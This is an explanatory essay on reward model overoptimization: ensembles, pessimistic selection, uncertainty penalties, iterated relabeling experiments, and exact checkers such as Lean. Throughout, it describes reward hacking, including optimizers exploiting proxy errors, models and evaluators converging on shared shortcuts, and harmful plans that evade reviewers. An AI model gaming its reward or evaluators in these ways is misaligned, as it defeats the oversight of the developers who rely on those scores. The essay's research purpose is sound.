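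In one of their tests, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. If every pair is equally correlated, this implies a correlation of 0.56, and averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones. In another test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Together they picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than individually, and none of the cautious rules clearly beat the mean. However, differences were hard to detect because the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt.

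*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. As an ensemble grows, independent and unbiased errors disappear, but a shared bias remains.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

Huang and colleagues, who proved the bound on best-of-n described earlier, use rarity under the base distribution as their measure of uncertainty. As before, ε is the proxy's mean squared error, and A measures how much more often a better method gives its answers than the base model does, so A is large when the base model covers good answers poorly. They first show that if A is at least 16, every selection method has cases in which it falls short of the better method by at least √(Aε)/4, however many answers it draws.

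Best-of-n can do worse than this limit because n determines both the chance of drawing a good answer and how strongly the selection exploits errors. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose separates the two. It draws n answers and gives each the weight

max(0, (U − t)/β),

where a larger β means more caution and t is the threshold at which the weights average 1. It then picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.4, and the method picks the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. For large n, this maximizes the average proxy minus a chi-squared penalty.

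If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about 11 times as likely as under the base model. An overrated answer that makes up one in 1,000 of the model's outputs would therefore be chosen at most about 1.1% of the time, whereas best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would almost always choose it. With the right β and a large enough n, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times √(Aε), which matches the theoretical limit. To halve this bound, ε must be four times smaller, compared with eight times smaller for best-of-n.

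The pessimistic method's advantage was smaller in experiments. On school mathematics problems with 8,192 candidate answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models was 5.6% less accurate than the language model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better than the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported results for its best β but held n fixed for best-of-n.

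*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes this approach as too conservative, because it penalizes rare answers equally whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Its own method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. If the network does this badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, and the method subtracts a penalty from its reward. The table gives the accuracy with 512 candidates:

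| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, although the network had been trained on only the first kind of problem. But ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked almost as well on the first set and better on the other two. Most of the benefit therefore came from rejecting strange answers, some of which may have had an obvious defect. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 was wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

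### Wrong without being uncertain

Pessimism fails if the optimizer's model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. A model of wind speed based on thousands of measurements near the ground may fit them very well and give a tiny standard error for heights above the boundary layer, where a different relation holds. Several models fitted to these measurements would probably agree there too. As with shrinkage, the search also favors options whose uncertainty the model understates.

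One reply is to consider more possibilities. Including the curve did this in the sugar example, and using separate pretraining runs does it to some extent for reward models. This helps if one of the possibilities is close to the truth. But nobody can list every way a relation might change, and a model that allowed for any change would be so uncertain beyond the data that the optimizer could never go there.

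Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty that include distance from the training data. The margin would then grow in unfamiliar regions even when all the reward models agree. This seems the most promising way to handle a change of regime, but it relies on detecting unfamiliar cases, which is hardest just outside the training distribution. Training the detector better does not always help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the networks that reproduced the reward model's features most accurately were slightly worse at preventing reward hacking, because they were also accurate on unusual answers. Distance also does not measure how abruptly the goal changes, which was the difficulty at the railway junction.

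Huang and colleagues' method does not require identifying which answers the reward model scores reliably, so a confident mistake about a rare answer does limited damage. But its guarantee depends on ε, and a developer who estimates ε from ordinary samples may miss the rare errors that matter.

None of these replies helps with a bias that also affects familiar cases. If most raters prefer flattery, collecting more of their judgments will shrink the margin but not the error. Outside evidence can expose such a bias, but it may take a lot of evidence to put a firm bound on the error. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate such a bound from 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. The result was too wide to be informative, and they estimate that a useful bound would have required about 100,000 pairs.

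## What is lost by staying near the data, and how can the data be extended?

Pessimism and limits on distance from the base distribution make an optimizer reject options for which it has little data or that are rare in that distribution. Some of those options may be much better than anything familiar.

### The cost of finding rare plans

MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose its base distribution is the trading plans that human traders might write, of which one in a billion is brilliant and one in ten billion would cause a crash. To find brilliant plans reliably, a quantilizer has to choose from about the top billionth. Its guarantee limits harm only to 1/q times that of the base distribution, where q is the fraction of plans it chooses from. Crashes could therefore become a billion times as likely,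 which would be a 10% chance each time it chooses a plan.

The guarantee depends on how common brilliant plans are compared with crashes. To keep the chance of a crash below 1%, brilliant plans must be at least 100 times as common as crashes. If better traders wrote a brilliant plan once in a thousand tries and caused crashes as rarely as before, choosing from the top thousandth would limit the chance of a crash to one in ten million.

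Limits on divergence have the same problem. Always choosing one of the one-in-a-billion plans takes a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by nearly 14,000 standard deviations. The top billionth of a normally distributed proxy averages only about 6 standard deviations above the mean. A KL limit of 21 would allow the search, but it would also allow a one-in-a-billion disaster to become certain. These limits are therefore mainly useful when the base model already produces good plans fairly often.

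### Investigating unfamiliar options

A penalty on unfamiliar outcomes also blocks new ideas, such as the laser in the surgery example.

One reply is to penalize uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity, because an optimizer can reduce its uncertainty by learning more. People often do this by trying a promising but risky plan on a small scale first. In the previous section, a team comparing 1,000 programmes preferred a familiar one with a lower estimate of 1.1 to an unfamiliar one with a lower estimate of 0.4, based on a single trial that gave 3.5. Suppose the team tries the unfamiliar programme eight more times and the nine trials average 2.6. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.33 and the lower estimate rises to 1.6, so the team now prefers the unfamiliar programme. A rule that compared programmes only with the original records would still exclude it.

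Statistics has not fully solved Goodhart's law, because an optimizer will not investigate an option if its estimate of that option is confident but wrong. Small trials can also mislead if scale changes the result. For example, a trading plan that works well with a thousand dollars may cause a crash with a hundred billion.

### Moving in steps

Developers of language models can learn more about unfamiliar answers by training in rounds. They optimize for a while, collect new judgments of the model's current answers, update the reward model and continue.

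Suppose developers train the trading system in nine rounds. In each round they keep the top tenth of its current plans and train it to write more plans like those. In the ideal case, this leads to the same one-in-a-billion plans as before. If the reward model ranks crash plans highly, they too become ten times as common in each round. But now people can review 10,000 plans after each round:

| After round | Increase since the start | Share of crash plans | Expected number among 10,000 reviewed |
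|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 million times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 million times | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 billion times | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

The reviewers will almost certainly see a crash plan by round 7, when such plans are still only one in a thousand. If they recognize the danger and the updated reward model gives these plans low scores, the remaining rounds can continue without crash plans. The method works only if brilliant plans resemble good ones, so that training on good plans makes brilliant ones more likely.

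Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that fresh judgments can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. They study a version of direct preference optimization that collects comparisons of the current model's answers in each round. As the model approaches its target, these comparisons become more informative, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C · log(1/ε) comparisons, where C is large if the starting model covers the target poorly. In the worst case, a method that uses only the starting model's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

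Both formulas contain C, so working in rounds does not by itself make up for a poor starting model. The target is also the model that best balances the goal against a KL penalty, which keeps it close to the base distribution. The proof assumes an exact judge; with an inexact one, the model would converge to the judge's preferences even where they differ from what people want.

### How much k rounds should gain

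Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning, V = d(α − β log d), to estimate the benefit of working in rounds. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance of d. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the goal, and the total is

V = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is a gain of βd · log k over a single round. The α term stays the same, so Gao and colleagues conclude that working in rounds does not change regressional error. This makes sense if the new labels are as noisy as the old ones, because each new reward model then has new errors for the optimizer to select.

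With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.72. The table shows the formula's results at that distance.

| Rounds (k) | Length of each round | α term | β term | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | −1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.72 | −0.42 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.72 | +0.52 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.72 | +1.77 | 4.49 |

A second round removes most of the loss from the β term. With four or more rounds, the β term becomes a gain, which is hard to believe if it represents extremal error. As the number of rounds increases, V would grow without limit at a fixed distance. This happens because the law has infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum k.

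This calculation assumes that α stays unchanged. If developers pool the labels from all rounds, the reward model learns from more data, which should reduce estimation noise and therefore some of the regressional error. But a bias that the raters share would remain in every round.

### Experiments with repeated relabeling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the method over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

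The gap between proxy and goal narrowed with each round. In the first round, V fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant that Wolf and colleagues tried. Fresh labels therefore extended the region where the proxy was reliable, but within each round the proxy and gold model scores still began to diverge again once the language model moved beyond the newly labeled answers.

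Pooling all the labels worked best, which could be because there was more data. But reward models trained only on the latest labels also did much better than the first round's models, with no more labels, so where the data lies matters as well as how much there is.

The best variant also restarted from the initial language model in every round, with only the reward model carrying anything over, so it did not take the successive steps that the calculation by Gao and colleagues assumes. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest language model, it did not recover from overoptimization, and its average V did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new models led to steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting. Restarting is safer, but it limits how far the model can eventually be optimized.

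The content of the labels matters too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert, writing a detailed assessment of each sample before scoring it. They measured each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores.

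| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the proxy's instructions | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Retraining the proxy on written assessments, fewer samples | about 80% | 100% |
| Retraining the proxy on written assessments, more samples | 100% | 100% |

The story runs that reached about 80% used up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and those that reached 100% used 3 times fewer. For experiment plans, reaching 100% took 10 times fewer. Updating the instructions helped little after the first round. A proxy retrained only on the expert's scores agreed well with the expert after each update, but the model began to overoptimize it again within 200 training steps every time. New expert scores can therefore make a proxy accurate on the model's current answers without making it reliable on later ones. Ye and Benton ran each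 method only once or twice, but these differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

How often to relabel depends on how fast the model's outputs change. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generation, found that within a few hundred updates, the generator left the region its fixed reward model had learned. It settled in a region where every video got a high score regardless of quality. *CoRe* addressed this by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current videos.

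### When fresh judgments fail

A gold model's labels are correct by definition, however strange the answers become, but human judges may be less reliable on unfamiliar work. In the experiments by Ye and Benton, the expert was much more capable than the model it judged, so the results may not carry over to models whose work is too difficult for their judges to assess.

Working in rounds also selects for whatever the reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers recognize 95% of crash plans and the updated reward model eliminates those. The other 5% begin as one in 200 billion of all plans and still become ten times as common with each round. They make up 0.5% of all plans after nine rounds and 5% after ten. Catching 95% of crash plans therefore delays the problem by little more than one round.

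Developers can save labor by letting another model judge the new answers, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and converge on shared shortcuts. Preventing this requires some evidence that comes from neither of them.

Other harms appear only after the optimizer has acted. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, but a poor design choice the model makes in a user's code may not cause trouble for months. By then, many more rounds of training may have reinforced the habit that led to it. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model, as Wolf and colleagues did by restarting, but they cannot undo a market crash. Steps are safest when people can judge an output before anyone acts on it.

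### When the proxy equals the goal

The trade-off disappears if the proxy is exact, meaning that U = V for every option. The error X is then always zero, so selection cannot favor it and no unusual case can reverse the relation between U and V. The search is not dangerous even if the base distribution produces a good option only once in a billion tries. In the experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, results kept improving when programs were selected by running every one, but declined when they were selected by a learned verifier.

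Formal proofs are the clearest example. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026), PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, accepted the proof.

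Four researchers who had settled a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture told PSI that its proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way". A reward model trained on ordinary proofs might have misjudged such an argument, but Lean applies the same rules to every step, familiar or not. Human judgment of proofs is less dependable. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be fallacious. Aaronson had not yet understood the new proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

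The second reason helps show whether the formal statement matches what people meant, which the first reason leaves open. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are on–off switches and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a switch is the average squared change in the value from flipping it. Under the conjecture, a polynomial of degree d and variance v must have some switch with an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are.

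If a formal version let the power depend on the number of switches, n, it would be easy to prove. The influences of all the switches add up to at least v, so at least one switch has an influence of at least v/n, and a large enough power makes the required influence smaller than that. Lean would accept this proof even though it would reveal almost nothing about quantum computers. A system searching for any proof that Lean accepts would probably find this one first.

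This gap is easier to manage than errors in a reward model. People can check a short statement once, before the search begins, and the check remains valid however far the search goes. They can still misread what a theorem implies. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist said the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, when it rules out large speedups only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

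A proxy that is exact for one goal can be inexact for another. If mathematicians want to understand why the conjecture is true, a proof that Lean accepts is only part of what they need. The four researchers wrote a separate exposition for people who want to study the argument.

For most goals, the hard part is stating them formally. A checker could confirm that a trading plan meets a formal definition of low risk, but the definition would be a proxy for what investors and regulators want. A strong enough search might find plans that meet the definition and still cause a crash.
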